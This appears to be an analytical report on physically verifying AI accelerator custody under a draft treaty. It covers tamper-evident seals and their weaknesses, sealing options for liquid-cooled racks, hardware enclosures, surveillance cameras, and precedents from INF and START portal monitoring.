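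The electronic seal is also better suited than a passive seal to a site where repairs are routine. A passive seal can only show whether someone has opened it, while the EOSS log shows when and for how long. The IAEA lets operators attach and detach electronic seals themselves, and inspectors then compare the log with the work the operator declared. In a data centre, inspectors could compare it with the repair records. A ten-minute opening that matches a declared repair would be less worrying than a three-hour one that matches nothing, although ten minutes could well be enough to swap a tray.

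The IAEA had not finished replacing the metal cap seal by August 2025. It had planned to expand the use of the new passive seal from 2023 and eventually replace all the old ones. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (August 2025) reported that the new seal "continues to gradually replace" the old one, but did not give the share replaced. A newer electronic seal, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, had also begun to replace the EOSS and was in use at eight facilities in four states.

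The IAEA takes a long time to change its seals. It was already working on modernising the metal seal in 2011. In 2020, it published about 40 requirements for a new passive seal (Smartt, *Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)*), and it announced the finished design in 2022. Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021), in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, say the IAEA had to balance cost, security and ease of use, and describe the old seal as ingrained in the culture of safeguards. An AI inspectorate that had to be ready within the draft treaty's 120 days could not develop a comparable seal in time, so it would have to start with existing seals, which potential cheats may have had years to study.

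Adhesive seals are easy to stick across the edge of a tray, but the IAEA intends its own adhesive seal only for temporary uses of 24 hours or less. It might suit a crate moving between two buildings, but not a rack that stays in place for years.

### From the factory to disposal

Johnston argues that a seal's effectiveness depends critically on its use protocol, meaning everything people do with it, officially and unofficially, from buying it to throwing it away. A good seal can therefore fail because of something that happened months before an inspector attached it.

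The main danger at the factory is that someone makes a duplicate seal. The metal cap seal is less exposed to this because the IAEA adds the scratches itself, after manufacture. The COBRA seal is even less exposed because its fibre pattern does not exist until the inspector closes the seal. An AI inspectorate would also benefit from seals whose identifying marks are created after manufacture, particularly if the seals came from a company in one of the rival states.

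The inspectorate would have to count the unused seals in storage, keep them where the operator's staff can't reach them, and record which inspector took each one. It would need to protect the reference images just as carefully, because a false seal would match if someone replaced the image on file with a picture of that seal.

The inspector attaches the seal after testing the contents and examining the enclosure. A second inspector could then check that the wire runs where it should and that the record matches the rack. This would take a few minutes and catch mistakes that inspectors might miss if they later checked only the seal.

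White and colleagues note that the longer a seal stays in the field, the longer an adversary has to plan an attack on it, so good practice is to replace individual seals periodically. It is also good practice to replace whole designs, because an adversary who finds a weakness in a design can exploit it for as long as inspectors keep using that design. By that standard, the IAEA has kept the metal cap seal for much too long.

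Inspectors have to examine the seal, the wire and the enclosure every time they return. Johnston mentions inspectors who claim to have checked a seal but didn't. Inspectors would be strongly tempted to skip checks in a noisy data hall with 1,400 almost identical racks. A seal reader that requires a fresh photograph of each seal makes skipping harder, and supervisors could review a random sample of the photographs afterwards.

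It would also be better to settle in advance what a doubtful seal means and who goes back to test the accelerators. An inspector who has to decide this while alone with an impatient site manager may attribute many doubtful seals to accidental damage.

The inspectorate would examine at least some of the removed seals in a laboratory and then destroy them so that nobody could study or reuse the parts. The IAEA also screens returned seals for radiation, but an inspectorate for AI chips could skip this step.

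### What independent testers found

In a vulnerability assessment, testers look for ways to open a seal and close it again without an inspector noticing. Los Alamos National Laboratory (1997) reported that Johnston and three colleagues had defeated all 94 seals they studied, making 132 successful entries. The seals ranged from cheap adhesive tape to expensive optical and electronic devices. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia presented the study as a warning about computers, which they considered highly vulnerable to physical tampering.

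In a more thorough assessment, *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) covered another 198 seals, many of them in critical use at the time. The team demonstrated 289 attacks and defeated every seal quickly, using simple methods available to almost anyone. Expensive seals did not perform much better than cheap ones, and high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many low-tech ones. By 2005, after 13 years of such work, Johnston believed it would always be possible to defeat any seal.

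Buying an electronic seal probably won't solve this problem. Checking more seals may not help either. If an operator has a way to defeat one type of seal, it will probably work on every seal of that type, so checking 1,400 of them may reveal no more than checking ten.

The studies do not measure how often a cheat would succeed in practice. The testers were experts who could choose their method and practise it, and one success was enough to count a seal as defeated, so the results can't be converted into the 90 or 50 per cent in the earlier example. Most users of seals also have lower standards than the IAEA, and according to White and colleagues, commercial loop seals do not meet the IAEA's requirements. On the other hand, a state that wanted to hide a cluster of accelerators could prepare far more than the Los Alamos team needed to.

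The IAEA has independent assessors examine its seals before it uses them. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (Brockman, Johnston and colleagues, 2010) describes a positive result as one of the requirements for deployment. This conflicts slightly with Johnston's own view that a seal can't "pass" an assessment any more than a person can pass an IQ test. Johnston considers an assessment that finds no weaknesses worthless, because every security device has many and the purpose of an assessment is to find and reduce them.

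Requiring a positive assessment before a seal can be deployed creates an incentive to approve it, because governments have already paid for years of development and a negative result can mean delay, extra cost or the end of the project. Brockman and colleagues therefore recommend involving the assessors from the earliest design stage, when changes are still possible. This takes longer and raises the initial cost, but a process of this kind produced an improved adhesive seal for the IAEA. An AI inspectorate would benefit from doing the same, ideally with assessors from each of the rival states.

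### How much careful use can help

Johnston considers dismissing seals as useless no more sensible than trusting them blindly. People buy safes even though they know a burglar can open one. In Johnston's experience, simple and inexpensive changes to a seal, or to the way people use it, can almost always dramatically improve how well it detects tampering. The 2002 study reached the same conclusion but added that users almost never make these changes.

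Such changes work partly because defeating a seal mainly means fooling people. An inspector who knows what a restored seal tends to look like is harder to fool than a warehouse worker who glances at it. New IAEA inspectors take a six-month, ten-module introductory course, which 15 people completed in the year to June 2024. The course is longer than the 120 days in the draft treaty, so the first AI inspectors would have to come from existing inspectorates or learn on the job.

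Layered measures also help if they fail for different reasons. The IAEA typically uses COBRA seals together with metal cap seals. Suppose a cheat has a 30 per cent chance of getting past each of them. If the two chances are independent, the cheat gets past both only 9 per cent of the time. The two seals are partly independent, because they are identified in different ways and the inspector checks one on site while laboratory staff check the other in Vienna. But if the same inspector attached both to a door with a loose hinge, both would be useless. Linking an electronic seal to a camera guards against different mistakes than a second seal on the same door would.

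Johnston's team also proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which start out holding secret information showing that nobody has opened them and erase it at the first opening. A conventional seal has to preserve the evidence of an opening until the inspector arrives, which gives a cheat time to hide or erase it. With an anti-evidence seal, the cheat would have to recreate information that no longer exists. The seal would also expose skipped inspections, because an inspector who never opened the container could not report the right code. One prototype cost less than $8 in parts. The EOSS protects its housing in a similar way, by erasing its keys.

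An inspectorate could test whether all this is enough by having its own testers secretly open and restore some of its seals, then counting how many the inspectors notice. If the inspectors caught all of 59 such attempts, the inspectorate could be 95 per cent confident that they would detect at least 95 per cent of similar ones. That would supply the missing detection probability, at least for the methods the testers had thought of. A cheating state may think of others, so the testing would have to continue for as long as the seals were in use.

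## Where could seals go on a cooled rack of accelerators?

A running rack of accelerators is harder to seal than a cask of spent fuel. Nobody needs to open the cask for decades, and nothing has to flow through it, whereas the rack needs coolant, electricity and data all the time, and technicians open it whenever something breaks. Inspectors have to decide how much to put behind each seal, from a single chip to a whole room, and the cooling system limits their options.

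### How cooling works on a current rack

With air cooling, fans draw cold air in at the front of a server, push it past metal fins on the chips and blow it out hot at the back. With liquid cooling, coolant flows through a cold plate, a hollow metal block that presses against the chip. The GB200 rack uses both, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware*. Coolant runs up and down the rack through pipes called manifolds, and from there through cold plates on the processors and accelerators in each tray. Fans cool the rest, including the network cards and drives.

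In the similar GB300 rack, liquid removes 118 kilowatts of heat and air removes 18, according to Lenovo, which sells a version of it. If the air warms by 15 °C and the coolant by 10 °C as they pass through the rack, each rack needs roughly a cubic metre of air and three litres of coolant every second.

Each tray's coolant connections and fast links to the other trays are at the back. Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray* tells the technician to switch off the tray, disconnect its external cables, slide it out by its two front handles and put it on a lifting device. If the tray is going back to the manufacturer, the technician blows out the coolant with compressed air for about five minutes, fills the cooling loop with nitrogen, and records the date, time, pressure and their own name on a tag. The tray then goes into a bag with Lenovo's tamper label. An inspectorate couldn't rely on that label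 because it wouldn't know who had spare labels.

Each rack also has nine trays of network switches, and Lenovo's *Remove an NVLink switch tray* lists the same coolant and nitrogen equipment for removing them. Leaks are another reason to open a rack, often in a hurry. NVIDIA's *Leak Detection* describes sensors at the cold plates and manifolds that feed a central log. A sample log, apparently from a test system, shows four alerts for "large" leaks in five weeks, three of them from the same tray. All four cleared within two minutes. A dishonest operator could use an alert like that as a good excuse to open a rack at night. Inspectors could compare the opening with the leak log, but the operator runs the software that keeps the log.

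NVIDIA's next-generation Vera Rubin rack, due to ship in the second half of 2026, will be easier to enclose. NVIDIA designed its trays without internal cables, hoses or fans. Liquid cools every component in a closed loop, as NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* explains, so the rack no longer needs a cubic metre of air per second. Technicians can also replace a switch tray while the rack keeps running. Assembling a compute tray takes five minutes instead of nearly two hours, so someone could presumably remove its accelerators faster too.

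### What an enclosure has to let through

An enclosure around one GB200 rack would need large openings for air, two pipes for coolant and cables for eight power shelves. Each compute tray also has up to 11 network sockets, or 198 for the rack, though an operator may not use them all.

An enclosure that only has to prevent removals can be much simpler than one that also has to prevent new connections. A tray is about 48 centimetres wide and 4.4 high, so a grille with finger-width holes over these openings would keep it in while letting air through. A finer mesh would also stop a loose accelerator. Neither would stop an optical fibre, which is less than a millimetre thick and could connect racks that the operator has declared as separate.

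To detect removals, a perforated front door might be enough, or even a steel bar across the trays with a seal at one end. The back needs a door as well, because the manifolds, power bar and cables are there. One fibre loop could pass through both doors, but inspectors would still have to check that nobody could unbolt the side panels.

The exhaust air at the back of the rack is hot enough to age batteries and soften some adhesives. A seal on the front door would stay close to room temperature, but sensors inside an enclosure would be more exposed to heat. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) warns that the high temperatures of accelerators may change the calibration of tamper sensors. A badly calibrated sensor could raise false alarms or miss a real opening.

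Vibration from fans and pumps could chafe a wire or work a fibre loose over several months. Fanless racks should help, although they don't make a hall quiet. Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's engineering superlab* gives a guess of 80 to 90 decibels for the noise around the new racks. There seem to be no published trials of nuclear seals on running AI racks, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. If heat and vibration together damaged 1 per cent of seals a year, a site with one seal on each of its 1,400 racks would have 14 false alarms a year. With one on each tray, it would have 252.

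### Five places to put a seal

The table compares five levels of sealing for the same 1,400 racks. It assumes that technicians remove each tray once every two years on average, a round number chosen for illustration. A different rate would produce the same pattern.

| Sealed unit | Seals needed | What an intact seal shows | How often repairs open each unit | Accelerators exposed each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
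| Chip module | 100,800 | Nobody has opened or replaced this accelerator | Rarely, outside a repair shop | 1 |
| Tray | 25,200 | The same four accelerators are in this tray | Once in two years | 4 |
| Rack | 1,400 | No tray has left or entered this rack | 9 times a year | 72 |
| Caged row of 20 racks | 70 | Nobody has entered this cage | 180 times a year | 1,440 |
| Room | One per door | Nobody has used this door | About 35 times a day | 100,800 |

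A seal on a chip module gives the most precise evidence about the accelerator but none about where it is, because the module could be moved to another country with its seal intact. The module also sits under a cold plate inside a closed tray, so inspectors couldn't see a passive seal on it without taking the tray out of service. A seal on the tray's lid doesn't show location either, since it travels with the tray. Inspectors need a second seal that joins the tray to the rack, or a sealed door in front, to show that the tray is still in its place.

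Seals on racks, cages and rooms show that their contents have stayed in place, but a repair to one tray opens the whole sealed unit. The site has 12,600 tray repairs a year wherever the seals go. If inspectors recheck every accelerator that a repair exposes, they must make about 50,000 checks a year with tray seals, about 900,000 with rack seals and 18 million with row seals. Sealing a single room would require 1.3 billion, so sealing the door of a working data hall is pointless.

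The true figures for racks and rows would be higher, because technicians also open them to deal with switches, cables and leaks. That work need not disturb the seal on a compute tray's lid. Power supplies also need replacing, but technicians can do this from the front of the GB300 rack while it runs, so inspectors could leave the power shelves outside the sealed door.

The operator could open the rows less often by doing repairs in batches. If technicians entered each caged row only once a month, row seals would lead to 1.2 million checks a year instead of 18 million. But a broken tray would wait two weeks on average for repair, which would leave about 525 trays, or 2 per cent of the site, idle at any time.

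Putting tray seals inside a sealed rack would work better. After a repair, inspectors would test the replacement tray and check the seals on the other 17 instead of testing the 68 accelerators inside them. That would still require about 214,000 seal checks a year, nearly eight times the IAEA's worldwide total in 2021. It would be practical only if the tray seals were electronic and reported automatically, or if inspectors checked a sample. Camera footage showing which tray the technician touched would reduce the work further.

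### Enclosures designed for AI hardware

Researchers have also proposed building the containment into the hardware. The best-known design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure enclosure that would hold each accelerator and its memory, along with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving would pass through the guarantee processor, which could check it against agreed rules. If sensors detected a break-in, the system would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses.

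The enclosure can be larger. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider boundaries around a chip, a circuit board, a tray, a rack or something larger. Engineers could design a large enclosure sooner because it needn't fit one particular accelerator so closely. But Petrie and colleagues point out that accelerators fail often and would be hard to repair without compromising a shared enclosure, and that an attacker who defeated it would get everything inside. Rack and row seals have the same problems.

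The designers would run a fine electrical conductor through the enclosure wall to detect a break-in, and measure its resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills through. The sensors would need a battery to keep working when the power is off. Another version derives a secret key from the electrical properties of the wall, so damage to the wall destroys the key. It needs no battery, but producing the key may take seconds, which could be too slow to stop some attacks.

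Cooling is the main obstacle to copying existing secure enclosures. Petrie and colleagues suggest an internal liquid loop with a heat exchanger at the wall, or a wall of metal foam that lets air through while a radio sensor checks its shape. The heat could also pass through a solid wall. They calculate that 700 watts from an H100-sized chip would create a temperature difference of 42 °C across two centimetres of copper. The chip would be at 62 °C if the outside were at 20 °C, and at about 87 °C with coolant at 45 °C, as in the Vera Rubin racks. A chip of the same size with twice the power would reach about 130 °C with that coolant, so a solid wall would have to be much thinner.

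Some of this technology is already on sale. IBM and a company called Private Machines make small cryptographic devices whose enclosures have the highest US government rating for physical protection. Someone broke an older IBM model, but nobody has publicly broken the current ones. These devices produce far less heat than an accelerator. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that work had begun on a FlexHEG prototype made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, but they did not expect it to meet all their security requirements. That same year, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari still classed FlexHEG as plausible but without a working prototype.

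*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a cruder design that could go around existing racks. A sheet-metal box with maintenance doors would enclose a group of eight racks. Air, water and cables would enter through ducts with at least two right-angled bends. Radio jammers, antennas and filters on the power cables would block or detect hidden signals, and a tempered glass plate under each rack would shatter if someone drilled up from a tunnel.

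This design is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending data past the inspectorate's network monitors. A box with a few doors and narrow, bent ducts is also a good place for a seal, though the design isn't specifically for custody. The 1,400 racks would need 175 boxes. At the repair rate assumed above, technicians would open each box about every five days and expose 576 accelerators each time, so a box would fall between a rack and a caged row on both measures.

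MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 per box, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the eight racks. Parts for the whole site would cost $6 million to $26 million, compared with $5.6 billion for the racks. The raw steel for each box would cost less than $450, and most of the cost would be for power filters and radio equipment. Guards and inspections would cost extra.

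These estimates come from a three-week research project, and nobody has built the box. Suppliers already sell the main components, and some existing shielded enclosures reduce radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. An enclosure for AI racks would have to let in much more air, power and cabling than those do, which makes good shielding harder. MIRI expects that countries would want to build a prototype and have people attack it before relying on the design.

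### Is evidence of tampering enough?

FlexHEG's self-destruct mechanism would be valuable if a single violation could do great harm before anyone responded, but it is also the hardest part to build. Ansari argues that international agreements don't need it and should aim, as the IAEA does, to make tampering leave evidence that inspectors can find later.

The argument depends on who is trying to cheat. Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting rules would mostly attack the software, and well-funded criminal groups might physically attack some chips. Ansari thinks making cheating cost more than compliance is enough against both. A state with a specialised semiconductor laboratory could probably defeat the protection on any individual chip, but it would have to repeat this painstaking work on thousands of chips. Ansari considers that economically implausible, and inspectors would have many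 chances to find traces. Ansari worries more about a state inserting a weakness at the factory, where it would affect every chip in a production run.

This is convincing for attacks that alter the inside of a chip, but less so for custody, where a cheat only needs to remove a tray and restore the seal. Petrie and Aarne similarly accept that people can defeat some older seals, but doubt that anyone could do so across a large fraction of a data centre without detection. A cheat wouldn't need a large fraction, because two of the site's 25,200 trays hold enough computing power to exceed the draft treaty's limit.

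Inspectors also need to discover tampering in time to act. Petrie and colleagues say that tamper evidence is useful only where inspectors can examine the chips and nobody needs to prevent misuse immediately. A thousand diverted H100s could reach the draft treaty's forbidden level in 12 days, so inspectors who visit quarterly could discover a broken seal too late to stop it. Ansari's standard is still more realistic because tamper-evident seals already exist, unlike self-destructing accelerators, but it needs frequent checks or seals that report remotely.

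A sealed rack probably also needs people on site. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, treats seals as one helpful layer among several. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon, if ever, be able to guarantee detection of tampering by a highly capable state. The paper therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will watch the equipment and that inspectors will examine random samples.

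### Chips in sealed storage

Almost all of these difficulties disappear when the chips are switched off. A tray in storage needs no air, coolant, power or network connection, so its container can be completely closed. It also needs no repairs, so no legitimate openings are expected and inspectors can investigate every broken seal. At a working site, a cheat could hide one illicit opening among 12,600 legitimate ones a year.

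The site would need few seals. Lenovo allows four packed trays on a pallet, so the site's 25,200 trays would fill 6,300 pallets. If a shipping container held 20 pallets, the trays would fit in 315 containers, each with one seal and 320 accelerators. If 1 per cent of the seals broke by accident each year, inspectors would have to open and recheck about three containers a year.

Inspectors would need to test the trays before packing, while the racks still had power and cooling, and then watch the trays go into the containers. Otherwise they might seal replicas like those in the Supermicro case. The nitrogen pressure in the cooling loops provides a small extra check. A pressure below the figure on the tag would mean that the loop had leaked or that someone had opened it, although anyone with a nitrogen cylinder could restore the pressure.

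Ordinary passive seals suit storage because they need no electricity, but smart enclosures may not suit it if they need power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that a chip would be open to tampering if its protection stopped whenever it lost power. An inspectorate would therefore have to maintain batteries in thousands of stored trays or use battery-free enclosures.

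The operator could also leave the racks where they are and switch them off. A seal on a circuit breaker shows only that nobody has used that breaker, and someone could bring in power by another cable. Inspectors would do better to disconnect the power and coolant from every rack, seal covers over the connections, and put their own meter on the building's supply. A GB200 rack draws about 120 kilowatts, so a single tray needs somewhat less than 7. If someone ran two trays, the meter would show the extra 13 kilowatts at once, because the hall should be using power only for lights and alarms. The same load would be too small to notice in a working hall, where 1,400 racks draw 168 megawatts.

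The drawback of storage is that nobody can use the chips. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, a commentary on another draft treaty, prefers monitored use for this reason, on the view that inspectors can track chips and verify what they are doing. It also considers destroying the chips, which would force a cheating state to start by building up its own chip production, a slow and conspicuous process. Storage doesn't provide that delay, because a state that expelled the inspectors could have its accelerators running again as soon as it had put the trays back, refilled the coolant and reconnected the power.

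## What can cameras and gate checks add to seals?

A seal on a rack can show that someone opened the door, but not what the person did inside. With about 35 tray repairs a day, inspectors who relied on rack seals alone would have to make about 900,000 accelerator tests a year. If cameras showed that the technician had touched only one tray each time, about 50,000 tests would be enough. Cameras can also cover places that have to stay open, such as corridors and loading docks. Gate checks could catch a stolen tray that the seals and cameras had missed.

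### How an IAEA camera works

*Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) describes the IAEA's current cameras. Each camera has a housing that reveals tampering and batteries that can run it for long periods if the site's power fails. A protected core contains the optical sensor, the most important electronics and the secret keys the camera uses to sign and encrypt its images. If anyone alters an image later, the signature no longer matches. Encryption keeps outsiders from viewing the images.

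The cameras take still pictures at set intervals, from one second to ten minutes or more. Still pictures use less battery power than continuous filming and are easier to analyse. Gabor Hadfi, who led the IAEA's surveillance team, told Fournier that less frequent pictures are enough in a store where anyone moving material would first have to install a crane. An electronic seal can also trigger a camera to take a picture when someone opens the seal.

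Some cameras send images to the IAEA in real time, while others store them until an inspector visits. In an older count by the IAEA, about 420 of its 1,250 cameras had a remote connection. A data hall would probably need a remote connection for every camera, because images of a theft would be of little use if inspectors saw them only after the stolen chips had finished a forbidden training run.

### What a picture leaves out

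In 1977, the IAEA acknowledged that its cameras could show that a cask or refuelling machine had moved, but not how many fuel elements it carried. Inspectors needed other checks to confirm the number.

The cameras of the time had other weaknesses. Most were modified Super-8 film cameras that held 7,200 pictures, enough for 25 days at one every five minutes. The pictures carried no date, and inspectors had to develop the film before they could discuss it with the operator. A newer television system could store 180,000 dated pictures on one tape, enough for about a year at one every three minutes, and could record in the dark with infrared light.

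Digital cameras have removed most of these limits, but the counting problem required other instruments. Some reactors replace fuel bundles several times a day, and radiation detectors there count the bundles as they leave the core. Inspectors then use the photographs to see what caused a change in the radiation readings.

The same problem would arise in a data hall. If a technician wheels a covered trolley out of a row, a picture can't show whether the trolley holds one tray or four. A power meter on the rack could help, as radiation detectors do at a reactor, because its reading would show how many trays had stopped. But the operator could switch off four trays and claim that three of them were only being restarted.

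A packing rule would be simpler. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, allowed only one missile in each container leaving a monitored factory, according to the US State Department's *Annex 5 Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*. An AI inspectorate could similarly require technicians to move one uncovered tray at a time past a fixed camera.

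### How often to take a picture

Suppose that removing a tray takes three minutes and the camera takes a picture every five minutes. If the removal starts at a random time, it has a three-in-five chance of coinciding with a picture, so 40 per cent of removals fall between pictures. For a removal that lasts *T* minutes and a longer interval of *I* minutes:

chance of no picture = 1 − *T*/*I*

This chance falls to zero when the interval is no longer than the removal. But inspectors would want at least two pictures to see which way the tray was moving, as they would at a spent-fuel pond. To be sure of *k* pictures of a removal that lasts *T*, they need an interval of *T*/*k* or less. For two pictures of a three-minute removal, that is at most 90 seconds.

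The three-minute removal time is only an assumption, and inspectors should plan for the shortest time a practised team could manage. The table compares removals taking three minutes and one minute.

| Time between pictures | Three-minute removal: chance of no picture | Three-minute removal: pictures guaranteed | One-minute removal: chance of no picture | One-minute removal: pictures guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
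| 10 minutes | 70% | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 40% | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| 90 seconds | 0% | 2 | 33% | 0 |
| 30 seconds | 0% | 6 | 0% | 2 |

An operator who knew when the camera took its pictures could avoid being photographed much more than 40 per cent of the time, by starting each three-minute removal just after one picture and finishing two minutes before the next. Completely random timing would prevent this, but with an average interval of five minutes the camera would miss 55 per cent of three-minute removals. Taking a picture every 30 seconds seems safer than relying on keeping the timing secret.

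Slow cameras are mainly a problem for small thefts. Two trays hold enough computing power to exceed the draft treaty's limit, and an operator who took them at separate random times would have a 16 per cent chance of avoiding the five-minute camera both times. For ten trays taken this way, the chance is about one in 10,000.

If the operator left the slot empty, any later picture would show the gap. The interval between pictures matters because a careful operator would fill the slot with a replica, and the pictures before and after the swap would look the same.

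### Where the cameras would go

Scher and Thiergart note that cameras are already standard in data centres, but expect that international inspectors would more likely install their own than use the operator's. They recommend pointing the cameras at the chips to confirm that nobody removes or tampers with them, adds unauthorised ones, or changes any agreed limits on the connections between them.

If neighbouring rows share an aisle, the example site's 70 rows of racks have about 70 aisles, including those behind the racks. Putting two cameras in each aisle would take about 140 cameras.

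The IAEA's wide-angle cameras have a 180-degree view, so one might replace four. That suits an open reactor hall better than a narrow data-centre aisle. If a lens spread 180 degrees across 3,000 pixels, a tray at the far end of a 20-rack row, about 12 metres away, would be three or four pixels high. With a 60-degree lens it would be about ten pixels high, which should be enough to show which tray a technician pulled out.

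Technicians, open rack doors and lifting devices would often block a camera's view of the trays from one side. A camera at each end of the aisle makes it harder to block both views, by accident or on purpose. If technicians still blocked the view during 5 per cent of repairs and inspectors then had to test the whole rack, the number of accelerator tests would rise from 50,000 to about 93,000 a year. Floor markings showing technicians where to stand and where to put the lifting device would be worthwhile.

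Even with a perfect view, inspectors can't tell a working tray from a good replica, so camera images can help them choose which trays to test again but can't replace the test. Images also show a thin new optical fibre poorly, although they may show the person installing it.

Outside the aisles, a camera at the loading dock needs to take pictures frequently because workers can load a crate onto a van in less than a minute. The spares room is a convenient place for a swap because it holds loose trays that technicians have good reason to handle. A camera there would need to cover the shelves as well as the door.

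Cameras near the pumps and heat exchangers could reveal new branches in the coolant pipes, which an operator might add to cool a cluster of undeclared accelerators hidden elsewhere in the building. A picture every few minutes would probably be enough, because pipework takes hours.

The cabinets that store the images and hold the backup batteries need protection too. The IAEA seals its own equipment, and an AI inspectorate could seal each cabinet and place it in view of two cameras. Each camera should also be in view of a second camera, so that the second would photograph anyone who approached the first.

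### Who looks at the pictures

At one picture every 30 seconds, 140 cameras would produce about 400,000 pictures a day. Most would show an empty aisle, and software that detects movement can discard those. If each of the day's 35 repairs takes half an hour and appears on two cameras, about 4,200 pictures would show a technician at work. An inspector who spent five seconds on each would need almost six hours.

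Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty on a larger scale. *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology*, by Wagman and Nicula-Golovei, reports that the IAEA maintained over 1,300 cameras in 2021. For more than two decades, inspectors reviewed the images with a program called GARS. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*, by Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021), describes the replacement for GARS, which plays the images from several cameras in sync. In a data centre, synchronised playback would help an inspector follow a trolley from the aisle to the spares room or the dock.

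Motion detection flags all movement, much of it irrelevant. In *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*, Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues describe work on machine-learning models that recognise objects, track them and flag relevant activity. In tests with spent-fuel casks, models of this kind were far more accurate than motion detection.

Inspectors at Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, are already starting to use such a tool, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed. According to the centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the tool cuts the number of events that people have to review by 98 per cent and still finds everything that matters. The same reduction in the data hall would leave an inspector with 84 pictures a day, which would take seven minutes to review.

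The reduction would probably be smaller in a data hall, because almost anyone near a rack could be taking a tray, and a theft looks much like a repair. The software would have to compare the pictures with the repair records to flag, for example, a technician opening the wrong rack or a tray going in the wrong direction. It would also need suitable training images. Rocha, Ruuska and colleagues, who built a tool for training models on nuclear surveillance images, list the lack of pretrained models among their difficulties. An AI inspectorate could produce its own examples by staging thefts among real repairs.

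The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025) reports that a workshop in January 2025 concluded that AI could not replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. The workshop also suggested exploring whether models that handle both text and images could detect unexpected movements. AI has improved much since then, so it could probably take over more of the review of camera pictures. But an operator who obtained a copy of the software could rehearse a theft until it raised no alarm. People should therefore still check a random sample of the pictures that the software dismisses.

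### Inspectors at a missile factory gate

The best precedent for gate checks is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. It banned a class of ground-launched missiles and let each side station up to 30 inspectors at one factory in the other's country. American inspectors went to Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah. They watched the gates day and night and patrolled the perimeter but could not enter the plants, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website.

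Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and canisters of similar size and weight, but the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. To tell the missiles apart, inspectors at the gate had to detect this 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister on a railway wagon.

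The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* allowed each factory one main gate, or portal, with at most one road and one railway line. The factory could have two other exits, which inspectors monitored with sensors, but any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile had to use the main gate. Inspectors could weigh and measure every vehicle, and they had to let it go if it was too small or too light to hold a banned missile. They could look inside the others, and the host state had to prove that any large covered object was not a banned missile. When the host declared a permitted missile of similar size, inspectors could measure its canister and take an image of the contents. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened.

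At Votkinsk, the imaging system was CargoScan, an American X-ray machine big enough for railway wagons. A year after the treaty entered into force, according to FAS, Soviet engineers still had to finish its buildings, and the Americans had yet to deliver and test the equipment. In March 1990, 21 months after entry into force, a missile left the plant while the two sides were arguing about whether CargoScan was ready. Lifflander (2015) describes this as a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. An AI inspectorate with 120 days to prepare would do well to choose scanners that are already on sale.

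START continued the monitoring at Votkinsk from 1995 under somewhat different rules, described in *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)* by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which supplied the American inspectors. Inspectors could no longer X-ray the missiles, but each missile now had a unique identifier that they could record. The host had to announce any large object at least 30 minutes before it reached the gate. If the host said a container held no missile, the host's escort could choose how to prove it, for example by letting inspectors measure the container or look inside.

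START also covered less obvious ways out of a monitored site. The treaty text published by FAS required a fence, allowed up to four staff exits, each no more than a metre wide, and prohibited open tunnels under the monitored strip around the site. The host had to give notice before putting up a crane near the boundary or landing an aircraft inside it, except in an emergency. The US State Department's *Annex 9 Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment* lists infrared beams to measure vehicles, cables that detected interference with the fence, weight sensors and cameras.

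Baker found no known major failure in the verification systems of the INF Treaty, START and its successor, New START. This is encouraging, but failures may have gone undetected, and gate checks were only one part of those systems. New START dropped the gate monitoring at Votkinsk. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes Linton Brooks, who negotiated START, as saying that the monitoring dated from a time of concern about large numbers of spare launchers. This reason for dropping gate checks would not apply to AI chips, because hidden stocks would be a central concern.

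### A gate for chips

The missile gates were manageable because missiles are large. At Magna, inspectors examined vehicles carrying a missile stage or any cargo that exceeded 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter. Two people could carry a compute tray through one of START's metre-wide staff exits, and an accelerator would fit in a rucksack. Inspectors at a gate for AI chips would therefore have to check almost everything that passed through, including crates, vans, tool bags and rubbish bins, and probably the staff as well.

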